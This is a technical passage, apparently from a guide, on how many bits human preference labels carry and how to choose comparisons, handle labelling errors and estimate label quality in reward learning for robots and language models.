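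Often the learner only needs to get close, and we can then replace M in the simpler form with M/N, where N is the largest number of candidates that a single guess can be close enough to. Suppose a customer would accept a ranking with one pair of neighbours swapped. Each ranking of eight outcomes is then close enough to itself and to seven others, so N is 8 and the logarithm falls from 15.3 bits to 12.3. The saving can be small, though. In group testing with many items, being allowed to miss a tenth of the defective items lowers the minimum number of tests by only about a tenth.

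### Lower bounds for the hardest reward function

Fano's inequality is most useful when each label carries much less than 1 bit, because counting records then gives only a weak bound. It also helps when there is no agreed prior. Statisticians often want a bound on the *minimax* error, which is the smallest worst-case error any method can achieve across all the reward functions being considered. The usual proof selects a set of reward functions that are hard to tell apart and gives them equal probabilities. A method's worst-case error is at least as large as its average error over this set, and Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on that average.

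Scarlett and Cevher illustrate the technique with a regression problem in which at most one weight is nonzero. The same construction works for comparisons. Suppose there are 1,000 features and a person cares about only one, with a weight of either 0.2 or −0.2. There are then 2,000 candidates, and specifying one takes 10.97 bits. Any two candidates are at least 0.2 × √2 = 0.28 apart, so an estimate within 0.14 of the truth identifies the right one.

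Now suppose that the outcomes in a comparison never differ by more than 1 on any feature. The better outcome then leads by at most 0.2, and a labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks it at most 55% of the time. An answer so close to a coin flip carries at most 0.0072 bits. To be right with a probability of 90%, the learner needs at least

(0.9 × 10.97 − 1) / 0.0072 ≈ 1,200 labels.

No method can do better for every reward function of this kind, even if it chooses its comparisons adaptively. Counting records would show only that the learner needs about 11 comparisons.

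Xing proves a general version for feedback from people with limited attention. This version replaces the information in each label with the largest KL divergence between the answers that any two candidates predict, which may differ from round to round. The minimum probability of error depends on the sum of these divergences, so many careless answers can be less informative than a few careful ones.

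*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) gives a similar formula. If a wrong choice costs 1 and a right one costs nothing, the average loss is at least 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M, where C is the capacity of the human feedback in bits and M is the number of candidate objectives. Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot bring the loss below this floor. That does not follow for repeated questions about one fixed objective, because the learner in the proof acts on a single feedback signal, and C is the capacity of that one signal. With 1,024 candidates and a capacity of half a bit, the floor after one signal is 85%. Eighteen signals about the same objective can carry up to 9 bits, which lowers the floor to zero. A floor can remain with unlimited labels only if there is some other problem, such as two objectives that produce identical answers.

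### Ties and ratings

Only the last step of the n-bit proof uses the fact that a label has two possible values. An answer with m possible values has at most log₂ m bits of entropy, so n such answers carry at most n log₂ m bits.

| Answer | Possible values | Most bits |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 2 | 1 |
| A, B or a tie | 3 | 1.58 |
| Five-point rating | 5 | 2.32 |
| Best of eight | 8 | 3 |
| Ranking of four | 24 | 4.58 |
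| Ranking of eight | 40,320 | 15.3 |
| Ten moves with four options each | 1,048,576 | 20 |

Ties can account for much of this capacity. Xing analysed 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, and 31% were ties. If the other votes split evenly between the two answers, each vote has an entropy of 1.58 bits, almost the maximum for three options. A developer who deletes the ties keeps at most 0.69 bits per vote collected. The loss may be smaller in practice, since a tie can mean that the voter either found the answers equally good or did not read them.

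More values on the scale do not always mean more useful bits. Eight ratings on a five-point scale cannot fully rank eight outcomes, even though the ratings can carry up to 18.6 bits and the ranking requires only 15.3. Some outcomes must share a rating because the scale has only five values. At best, three pairs do, which leaves eight possible orders, and identifying the correct one takes 3 more bits.

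Random variation also reduces the useful precision. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a language model graded solutions to mathematics problems on a nearly continuous scale from 0 to 1. When it graded 200 solutions five times each, the repeated scores had a standard deviation of 0.087, so the second decimal place of such a score is mostly noise.

People may also understand the grades differently, in which case some of the information in a rating is about how the rater uses the scale. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) recommends instructions that attach a number to each grade, such as 70% for "slightly better". It also argues for training on these finer grades instead of reducing them to two values.

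The capacities in the table are upper limits, and the information obtained can be much lower. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. One answer carried 0.33 bits about the signed difference between the bars, meaning which was closer and by how much, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The time a person took to answer carried 0.035 bits about the size, because people decided faster when the difference was large. Judging angles is not the same as judging preferences, but the result suggests that response times are an easy-to-collect source of extra information. Recording them along with the labels gives each answer more than two possible values, so the limit of 1 bit per comparison no longer applies.

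### Full rankings and the pairs inside them

A labeller who ranks K items from best to worst chooses among K! orders, so the ranking carries at most log₂(K!) bits. For four items, this is log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits.

Developers often break a ranking into pairs before training. A ranking of four items makes six pairs but carries at most 4.6 bits, not 6. Six separate labels could form 64 patterns, but 40 of these contain a contradiction, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A single ranking can produce only the other 24, and log₂ 24 is about 4.6.

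If the labeller instead judges each of the six pairs separately, the answers can contradict each other and the limit is 6 bits. At most 4.6 of those bits can be about the order of the items, because the order has at most 4.6 bits of entropy. Any remaining bits must be about something else, such as how much the items' rewards differ.

The distinction matters when a learner estimates its own certainty. A labeller who misjudges one item may get three pairs wrong at once, so a learner that treats the six pairs as independent evidence will count the same mistake three times and become too confident. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) also breaks rankings into pairs, to estimate how often each item beats each other item, but counts every ranking as one observation.

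A full ranking of eight items can carry at most 15.3 bits, while an answer that names only the winner can carry at most 3. The actual loss can be greater, because an item that rarely wins produces almost no evidence about its place among the others. Alovisetti and colleagues prove that the number of winner-only answers needed depends on how often the least successful item comes first, a problem that full rankings do not have.

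In the mathematics project, thousands of pairs contained little information. The language model graded eight solutions to each of 450 problems, and the first stage of training paired the best solution with each of the other seven, producing 3,150 pairs. Knowing which solution was best is enough to determine all seven pairs for a problem. Identifying one solution among eight takes 3 bits, so the 3,150 pairs contain at most 1,350 bits in total. Complete rankings for all the problems would take 6,885 bits if every order were equally likely.

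### Demonstrations

In a demonstration, a person shows the learner what to do. A demonstration of T actions with A options each can carry up to T log₂ A bits. Ten moves on a grid with four directions can carry up to 20 bits, the same maximum as 20 comparisons. A person can also give feedback by stopping a robot partway through a planned path of T steps. The person chooses among T + 1 stopping points, so that choice carries at most log₂(T + 1) bits.

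Demonstrations have a much higher capacity than comparisons, but they don't necessarily provide more information about R. Ghosal and colleagues tested this in simulated navigation tasks with 1,000 candidate reward functions, where feedback could supply no more than 10 bits in total. They varied how strongly the simulated person favoured better options, from almost random to nearly perfect choice. With the same level of error applied to both types of feedback, demonstrations were more informative when the person chose well, but comparisons were more informative when the person chose badly.

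The number of demonstrations required still grows with the number of bits. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) considers a learner that is given N possible reward functions and must come within ε of the demonstrator's average reward. If the demonstrator may be imperfect and the learner gives one response, the worst-case number of demonstrations grows like log N/ε². Log N is the entropy of N equally likely reward functions, so for a fixed ε, doubling the number of bits doubles the number of demonstrations.

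If the learner may give two responses and is scored on the better one, the ε² becomes ε. Chakraborty and Ma illustrate the difference with a task that has two possible answers, only one of them right. Suppose the demonstrator gives the right answer 52% of the time. To come within 0.01 of that accuracy, a learner limited to one response has to find out which answer is more common, which takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations. A learner that can return both answers needs no demonstrations, because one of the two must be right.

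## Choose comparisons that waste few labels

Most labels carry much less than the maximum of 1 bit, partly because labellers make errors. The rest of the shortfall depends on which pairs the learner selects for comparison, so a team can reduce it without finding better labellers.

### Where the missing bits go

If the labeller never errs, a comparison yields a full bit about the ranking only when the learner considers both answers equally likely. A 60–40 split still yields 0.97 bits, but the yield falls to 0.47 bits when the learner is already 90% sure of the answer, and to 0.08 bits at 99%.

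Sometimes no available pair divides the candidates evenly. Suppose the company with eight draft replies wants to know only which is best, which takes 3 bits, and runs a knockout tournament. Either reply is equally likely to win the first match, so the result gives 1 bit of information about the ranking. If A beats B, then B is out, A's chance of being the best doubles to one in four, and the other six replies stay at one in eight. The uncertainty about which reply is best falls only from 3 bits to 2.75, because the other three quarters of a bit concerns the order of the remaining replies, which the company doesn't need.

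| Round | Comparisons | Bits about the favourite from each | Bits in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Final | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The tournament takes seven comparisons to collect 3 bits, and seven is the minimum for any plan.

Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* describes the same obstacle more generally. Suppose a listener likes only a narrow range of some setting, and that range could be in any of 1,000 places. Each question about a single point rules out one place, so even the best learner needs about 500 questions for an even chance of finding the range. If the range covers a quarter of the scale, a few random questions will hit it, and the learner can then find both ends by repeated halving. The number of questions needed therefore depends on what the listener likes, which nobody knows in advance.

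A wider choice of questions can remove the obstacle. Three questions of the form "is the best reply among these four?" would find the best of eight, although the labeller would have to read more replies per question. Dasgupta gives a geometric example in which adding a few items of a different kind makes halving possible in every case. But the learner may have to search through a huge number of unlabelled items to find the useful ones.

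### Random pairs against chosen pairs

Suppose a railway wants to know how much an hour of a commuter's time is worth, which could be anything from £0 to £100. In each comparison, the commuter chooses between the ordinary train and one that is an hour faster but costs £x more. The commuter picks the faster train if the hour is worth more than £x.

With random prices, the learner knows only that the value lies between the highest price the commuter accepted and the lowest one refused. That gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n answers. A learner that always asks about the middle of the gap halves it each time. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, give the figures for this kind of problem. An error of 0.001 of the range, here 10 pence, takes on the order of 1,000 random labels but only about 10 chosen ones. (Someone who already knew the value could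 convey it with two examples.)

The ten chosen labels yield 1 bit each. The thousand random labels yield about 9.4 bits in total, less than 0.01 bits each. Once the gap is narrow, nearly every random price falls outside it, so the learner can predict the answer.

The difference is smaller for a full ranking of the eight drafts. Merge insertion, a sorting method, never needs more than 16 comparisons, the minimum set by counting the possible rankings. Choosing pairs at random takes about 25 of the 28 possible comparisons on average. Only a direct comparison can settle the order of two neighbours in the ranking, so all seven neighbouring pairs must come up.

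Features can make the difference very large. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, consider n items in a space with d dimensions, one for each feature. The person has an ideal point in that space and always prefers the item closer to it. (Rewards that are weighted sums of the features also fit this description.) The learner knows every item's position but not the ideal point. Jamieson and Nowak also assume that the answers never contradict the ranking and that all rankings the geometry allows are equally likely.

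The number of possible rankings then grows like n²ᵈ, far more slowly than n!. For 100 items and ten features, this reduces the entropy from 525 bits to about 100.

Their algorithm takes the items in random order and places each one among those before it. It asks for a comparison only if the earlier answers don't already imply the result. Every answer puts the ideal point on one side of a boundary halfway between two items, and the region where the point could be soon becomes so small that few new boundaries cross it. Once k items are in place, the probability that the algorithm has to ask for a given comparison with the next item is at most proportional to d/k². There are k possible comparisons, so the next item takes on the order of d/k questions, and the total for all n items is on the order of d log n. In simulations with 100 items, the number of questions never exceeded twice the number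 of bits in the ranking.

Choosing pairs at random works extremely badly here. If the learner picks m of the N possible pairs at random, the probability that the answers determine the ranking is at most (m/N)ᵈ. With ten features, querying half of the 4,950 pairs gives a chance of less than one in a thousand. For an even chance, the learner must query at least 93% of them.

The d log n bound applies to the average number of questions. With two or more features, some arrangements of the items can require at least n − 1 questions. Real answers also contain contradictions. Jamieson and Nowak tested an error-tolerant version of the method on human judgements of how similar 100 sounds were, using a two-dimensional map of the sounds. It used 14.5% of the comparisons on average, and its results differed from 31% of the human judgements, compared with 23% for the map itself, which they had fitted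 to all the similarity data.

### The information-gain rule

Halving and sorting need nearly error-free answers and a problem with a convenient structure. The *information-gain rule* works with any prior and any labeller model. For each possible comparison Q it calculates the mutual information between the answer and the objective,

I(R;L|Q) = H(L|Q) − E[H(L|Q,R)],

and the learner asks the comparison with the highest score.

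Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, calculate it for robots whose reward is a weighted sum of features:

1. Draw M sets of weights from the posterior, meaning the learner's probabilities given all the labels so far. A random walk that visits each region in proportion to its probability can do this without listing every possibility.
2. For each candidate pair, use the labeller model to work out the probability of the answer "A" under each set of weights.
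3. Average these M probabilities and take the entropy of the result.
4. Take the entropy of each of the M probabilities separately, and average those entropies.
5. Subtract the result of step 4 from that of step 3.

After the labeller answers the best pair, the learner updates its probabilities and starts again.

Suppose M is 4 and there are four pairs to choose from. The table's last column gives each pair's score under volume removal, an older rule.

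| Pair | Probability of "A" under each sample | Entropy of predicted answer | Average entropy given the objective | Information gain | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| X | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Y | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Z | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

Pair W is the best choice because the learner cannot predict the answer, but a labeller with any of the four objectives would answer confidently. Pair Y is useless because all four objectives would lead to the same answer. Pair X is also useless because the labeller would be guessing no matter which objective was right.

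The rule looks only one question ahead because finding the best whole series of questions is computationally intractable in general. Pallone and colleagues show that planning further ahead would not help if the flip rate is the same for every pair and the learner can construct any options it likes. The learner can then always find an even split, so each label removes the same number of bits regardless of the earlier questions and answers. With a fixed list of options, the learner may have to accept an uneven split, but the loss is only proportional to the square of the imbalance.

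Guarantees for other cases are looser. Bıyık and colleagues argue that choosing questions one step at a time can gather a fraction 1 − ε of the information in the best series by asking ln(1/ε) times as many questions. Reaching 95% would therefore take about three times as many. Their proof treats the questions as a fixed set, so it doesn't account for what the best adaptive plan could gain by reacting to the answers. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) covers adaptive choice even when no candidate fits all the labels. Its algorithm needs at most on the order of log |H| times as many queries as the best possible algorithm, where |H| is the number of candidates.

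### Why volume removal can pick pairs that teach nothing

Volume removal was a popular rule for robots before information gain. It picks the pair whose answer should eliminate the most probability from the candidates, before the learner rescales what is left so that it adds up to 1. For two options the score is

1 − p² − (1 − p)²,

where p is the average probability of the answer "A". The score depends only on how unpredictable the answer is. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 whenever p is ½, so pairs W and X tie for first place in the table.

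Bıyık and colleagues prove that two identical trajectories always achieve the rule's maximum score. Every objective gives the two answers equal probability, so the person's choice teaches the learner nothing. They explain that the rule worked in practice only because the numerical search usually stopped at a different pair that scored higher than its neighbours. Even so, the rule often chose nearly identical pairs. A robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second, might ask a person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

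How badly volume removal performs depends on the labeller model. If the flip rate is the same for every pair, step 4 gives the same number for all of them, so the two rules rank the pairs identically. Under the Bradley–Terry model, errors become more frequent as the difference in reward shrinks, so the two rules rank the pairs differently.

This also helps explain advice that seems to contradict the robot research. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends pairs of responses with nearly equal rewards, on the grounds that these are the most ambiguous. A near-tie is informative if the two options have very different features, such as a slow, cheap train and a fast, expensive one, because a small change in the weights would change which option is preferred. Two almost identical options are also nearly tied, but they stay nearly tied under any weights.

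### Tests with robots

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules in four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into baskets, and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. They simulated 100 users, each with a random set of weights and Bradley–Terry errors in their answers, and let the learner choose from 500,000 ready-made pairs. The learner learned the weights faster with information gain in all four tasks. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers than with volume removal, and slightly fewer than with random pairs. Adding an "about equal" option helped volume removal, because identical trajectories no longer had the highest score, but information gain still did better.

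They then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule produced each question. People found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In driving and tossing, volume removal also produced significantly more pairs that people could not tell apart. At the end of those two tasks, participants saw one trajectory optimised for each set of learned weights and significantly preferred the one from information gain.

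The study supports information gain over volume removal, but only for rewards with a few weights. Sampling is cheap there.

### Batches and large reward models

Language-model projects usually send out many comparisons at once, so the learner cannot use one answer to choose the next question, and the highest-scoring pairs may be near-copies of one another. If two error-free labels answer the same question, the second adds no information. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) therefore choose batches for variety as well as information. Their main method uses determinantal point processes, which draw random sets in which similar items are unlikely to appear together. Larger batches reduce waiting time and let several people work in parallel, but they usually take more labels to reach the same result.

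The other difficulty is model size. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) explains that the original method had been limited to small models, such as linear ones, because it must draw reward functions from the posterior. For neural networks, researchers use approximations. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) trained several networks from different random starting points and treated them as samples from the posterior. If a fraction p of the networks prefer A, their disagreement score is p(1 − p). Picking pairs by this score worked better than picking them by information gain, even though the score ignores how confident each network is. Information gain calculated from a handful of networks may be a poor estimate of the true value.

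*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) approximates the posterior only for the reward model's last layer, which has about 512 parameters. It fits a normal distribution around the best values, with a spread that depends on how sharply the loss rises nearby. To choose a comparison, the learner draws parameters at random from this distribution and takes the response that scores highest under them. It pairs that response either with another strong one or with the one whose chance of beating it is most uncertain. A setting α controls the balance between these two options.

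They tried this on a small language model, Pythia-70M, with another reward model standing in for the human labellers. After 1,400 labels, the best mixture predicted 59.7% of new labels correctly, against 56.1% for random pairs, averaged over three runs. After 3,500 labels, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, but from a single run. The random-pair model did worse with more labels, which suggests chance differences between runs are large. At 3,500 labels, the best setting used only strong rivals, and the one that used only uncertain rivals reached 58.7%.

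### Designing the whole set in advance

In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) choose all the comparisons before anyone labels them. They propose generating a large pool of responses for each prompt and paying for labels only on the most useful pairs, because responses cost much less to generate than to label. Their theory covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on labelled pairs without a separate reward model.

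A *design* D is a probability distribution over the available pairs, from which the project draws n pairs to label. For each pair e, the vector g(e) records how much the model's implied lead of one response over the other would change if each parameter changed slightly. The information matrix is the average

Σ_D = E[g(e) g(e)ᵀ].

It is large in the directions that the chosen pairs measure well. A second matrix, I, records how strongly each direction affects the responses of the finished model. Han and colleagues prove that the shortfall in performance, compared with the best possible model, is governed by

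tr(I Σ_D⁻¹) / n,

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. (If Σ_D has no ordinary inverse, they use a generalised one.) Performance here means expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. With enough labels, DPO's shortfall is at most a constant times this quantity, with high probability. For any method that uses the same design, the shortfall averaged over a prior is at least another constant times the average of the same quantity. The bounds therefore match in form, though the constants differ.

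Suppose there are two directions and each pair measures only one of them. The first matters nine times as much as the second, so I has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. If a share s of the labels goes to the first direction, the trace is 9/s + 1/(1 − s). Splitting the labels evenly gives 20. The best split puts three quarters of them on the first direction and gives 16, so it needs 20% fewer labels for the same bound. Putting every label on the first direction would leave the second unmeasured, however large n is.

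The ideal design depends on the parameters of the best model, which nobody knows before training. Han and colleagues use the starting model's parameters instead and prove that the resulting design is nearly as good if training does not move the parameters far. In simulations, the two designs performed almost identically. Choosing responses in proportion to how often the starting model produced them did poorly, even with more labels.

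In one simulation with 200 prompts, 16 responses to each and 12 features, their design had a smaller shortfall than two earlier methods at every label budget, by 4–44% against Dope and 58–61% against a single-batch version of ActiveDPO. If the shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of labels, as the theory predicts, the design would match each method's shortfall with that same percentage fewer labels.

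The tests with real language models had simpler baselines. GPT-2-large was trained to write positive film reviews from 175 labels. It earned more reward at the same distance from the original model when the design chose the pairs than when the choice was arbitrary. Pythia-2.8B was trained on 80,400 or 96,480 pairs from a pool of 160,800 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, its responses won more often when the design chose the pairs. Both models are very small by current standards, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may hold only approximately for large ones.

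Other results for language models disagree about how much choosing pairs helps. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat fixed selection methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. Its two new rules favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, almost the opposite of seeking near-ties, because such pairs are good for fine-tuning a language model. That is a different goal from learning the reward function with the fewest labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared a rule based on uncertainty and reward margins with random selection at equal budgets, and found little advantage over random selection. When a well-trained model generates the responses, the pool may already be rich enough for random pairs to work well. A project should therefore test its selection rule against random pairs in a pilot before counting on any saving.

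### What a wrong labeller model costs

All these selection rules rely on a model of the labeller, and mistakes in that model can do more damage when the learner chooses its own questions. Suppose an hour is worth £30 to the commuter, who mistakenly says yes to £50 on the first question. A learner that assumes error-free answers rules out everything below £50. The commuter correctly refuses £75, then £62.50, and so on through the nine remaining questions, and the learner settles just above £50 with an apparent precision of 10 pence. With a flip rate of 5%, at least one of the ten answers is wrong 40% of the time. A thousand random questions would produce about 50 wrong answers, but the 950 correct ones would outweigh them.

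The nine refusals in a row were a warning sign, because the learner had assigned each one a probability of one half, which gave the whole run a probability of 1 in 512. A learner that allowed for errors would have rechecked the first answer.

Bıyık and colleagues note that their method is limited by the accuracy of its labeller model. They show how the learner can estimate a labeller's sensitivity to differences in reward together with the weights. This helps only if the labeller's real errors have the form the model assumes.

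Systematic bias is harder to deal with. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) studies language models that stand in for human labellers, and shows that errors that balance out under the original distribution of comparisons can stop doing so when pairs are chosen actively. Suppose a judge overrates long answers. In random pairs, the more accurate answer may be the longer one about half the time, so the bias favours accuracy as often as it counts against it. If the selection rule mostly picks pairs in which the accurate answer is shorter, the bias usually counts against accuracy, and the learner underestimates how much people value it. Testing the judge against people on random pairs could miss this, so the test should use the pairs that the learner selects.

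## Discount for random labelling errors

Only an error-free label can carry a full bit. Labellers misread answers, click the wrong button and change their minds, and even occasional errors remove a surprisingly large share of the information.

### The capacity of a label

Suppose a labeller has a flip rate of e for every pair, whichever answer is right. Someone who knows the objective is then unsure only whether the labeller slipped, so for that person the label has an entropy of H₂(e). For the learner its entropy is at most 1 bit. The information in the label is the difference between the two, which is at most

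C(e) = 1 − H₂(e) = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits. This is the *capacity* of the label, and a label reaches it when the learner considers both answers equally likely.

At a flip rate of 10%, H₂(e) is 0.47 and the capacity is 0.53. One wrong answer in ten removes almost half the information because the learner does not know which answers are wrong, and identifying them would take 0.47 bits per label. At 50% the capacity is zero. Above 50% it rises again, since a labeller who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right if the learner knows to reverse the answers.

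Pallone and colleagues prove that n such labels leave an average of at least H(R) − nC(e) bits of uncertainty, even if the learner chooses each comparison after seeing the earlier answers. They assume that, given the right answer to the current question, the label doesn't depend on the objective or on earlier questions and answers.

In the eight-outcome example, suppose the company accepts a 5% chance of a wrong ranking. Fano's inequality then allows at most

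H₂(0.05) + 0.05 × log₂ 40,319 = 0.29 + 0.76 = 1.05 bits

of remaining uncertainty. The labels must supply the other 14.25 bits, and 14.25/0.531 = 26.8, so the company needs at least 27 labels at a flip rate of 10%. Without errors the minimum is 16.

The information in a label depends on the pattern of errors as well as their rate. A labeller who is distracted on a fifth of the questions and clicks at random on those has a flip rate of 10%. If the labeller always clicks the left-hand answer when distracted, the average error rate is still 10% when both answers are equally likely to be preferred, but each label carries more information, 0.61 bits, because every click on the right-hand answer reflects a real preference. The learner must account for this habit to benefit from it.

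### Why comparisons cannot reach capacity

Shannon proved that a sender on a noisy line can transmit at a rate as close to the line's capacity as desired by using a code in which each symbol depends on much of the message, so that errors in some symbols can be corrected using the others. A labeller who can only say which of two outcomes is better cannot use such a code.

Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, worked out what this costs. To rank a long list of n items with almost no chance of error, a learner needs about

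[ 1/C(e) + 1/((1 − 2e) log₂((1 − e)/e)) ] × n log₂ n

labels, and they give a method that achieves this. For a long list, n log₂ n is close to the entropy of the ranking, so the bracket is the number of labels per bit. At a flip rate of 10% it is 1.883 + 0.394 = 2.278. Capacity alone would suggest 1.883, while the best guarantee before their work was 6.213.

The first term is the number of labels needed to supply the bits themselves, and the second is the number needed to check neighbours. Each of the n − 1 pairs of neighbours needs its own direct comparison, and the chance of error on each must fall to roughly 1 in n. At a flip rate of 10%, each repeat of a comparison multiplies the odds in favour of the answer given by 9. On a logarithmic scale, that is a step of 3.17 bits. The step is in the right direction nine times out of ten, so the average progress per label is 0.8 × 3.17 = 2.54 bits.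 The learner needs about log₂ n bits of progress per pair.

Gu and Xu show that the two terms must be added, because the same labels cannot serve both purposes. They make the problem easier by dividing the sorted list into short blocks and telling the learner, without error and without using extra labels, whenever it compares two items from the same block. Finding the right block for every item still takes nearly all the n log₂ n bits, and only comparisons between blocks supply them. The comparisons that check neighbours within a block are therefore additional.

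| Flip rate | Capacity | Labels per bit, from capacity | Labels per bit, when sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 1.40 | 1.66 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.88 | 2.28 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3.60 | 4.43 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.42 | 10.47 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34.4 | 43.0 |

The last column applies to long lists and is unreliable for eight outcomes, but a simple method gives an upper bound for that case. Merge insertion needs at most 16 comparisons, and the learner can repeat each one until one answer is three ahead of the other. At a flip rate of 10%, each repeated comparison gives the wrong result once in 730 times and takes 3.7 labels on average. The whole ranking then takes about 60 labels, with at most a 2.2% chance of error. The best method for a 5% chance of error needs between 27 and 60 labels.

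Errors may matter less if the aim is a better system instead of a complete ranking. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how much reward a model can gain from M comparisons if it must stay within a KL divergence of K from the original model. The best achievable gain grows roughly like √min(log M, K), with or without Bradley–Terry errors. Errors weaken the guarantee when data are scarce, but not when M and K are large. The proof scores each response in a chosen set by its share of wins against all the others, so the errors average out. The formula also fitted experiments in which small reward models learned from up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. Because of the logarithm, extra labels bring smaller and smaller gains, even when they contain no errors.

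### From agreement to bits

A team cannot usually measure the flip rate directly, because it does not know the right answers. It can measure how often two labellers agree. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so if they err independently with the same flip rate, the agreement is

a = (1 − e)² + e² = ½ + ½(1 − 2e)².

The paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), found agreement of 72.6% among the labellers who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group. With a = 0.73, the calculation is:

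- (1 − 2e)² = 2 × 0.73 − 1 = 0.46
- 1 − 2e = 0.678, so e = 0.161
- C(e) = 1 − H₂(0.161) = 1 − 0.636 = 0.36 bits per label.

The eight-outcome example would then need at least 40 labels.

This assumes that all pairs are equally hard. At the other extreme, a share c of the pairs are so clear that everyone gets them right, and labellers choose at random on the rest, so two labellers agree on those half the time. Then 0.73 = c + ½(1 − c), which gives c = 0.46. The clear pairs carry up to 1 bit each and the others none, so the average is up to 0.46 bits. For any other mixture of easy and hard pairs, the upper limit on the average is between 0.36 and 0.46 bits, because the graph of capacity against (1 − 2e)² curves upwards from 0 to 1.

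Only a learner that knows which pairs are clear can reach the higher figure. If it cannot tell, every label appears to have a flip rate of 27%, which is half the share of labels that are coin flips, and carries at most 0.16 bits. Uneven difficulty therefore helps a learner that can recognise it, but is otherwise a serious handicap.

Many papers report Fleiss' κ, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. When the two answers are equally common, κ equals 2a − 1, which is also the higher estimate in bits. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs. Their agreement was 71.4% and κ was 0.428, so a label carried between 0.34 and 0.43 bits if the errors were independent. Across subjects, κ ranged from 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law and regulation.

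The same paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on these labels. That follows only if all the disagreement comes from pairs where each label is effectively a coin flip. If the pairs were equally hard, the flip rate would be 17%, and a model that always gave the right answer would match a single expert 83% of the time.

Three labels per pair are too few to tell which case applies. With two possible answers, the average agreement determines the share of pairs with unanimous labels, whatever the mixture of easy and hard pairs. Here it implies 57.1%, close to the experts' actual 57.8%. More labels per pair can distinguish the cases. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 labels for each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended questions. At 73% agreement, all 25 labels would match on about 1% of pairs if the pairs were equally hard, and on 46% if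 they were a mixture of clear cases and coin flips.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons of summaries to about 80% on the easiest. Variation of this size hardly changes the count. A dataset with half its pairs at 65% agreement and half at 80% would carry 0.36 bits per label, compared with 0.35 if every pair had the average agreement.

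The conversion fails when errors are not independent. The researchers in the summarisation project agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, but people who talk to each other can settle on the same mistake. In *TaP* (2025), human labellers agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 samples, and language models on more than 90%. The formula would give the models at least 0.70 bits per label, but models with similar training may share errors that their agreement does not reveal.

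### When asking again helps

Asking the same question twice helps only if each answer has an independent chance of being wrong. If a labeller misunderstood the question and will misunderstand it again, the second label adds no information.

Even when errors are independent between repeats, repeating a question is an inefficient use of labels. At a flip rate of 10%, three labels on one question with evenly balanced answers provide 0.86 bits about the right answer, or 0.82 if the team keeps only the majority vote. Three labels on three different questions can provide 1.59 bits. Repetition is worthwhile where no other question will do, as when comparing two neighbours in a ranking, and it takes fewer labels if the learner stops early. Stopping as soon as one answer is two ahead takes 2.4 labels on average and gives the wrong result 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.8% for a majority of three.

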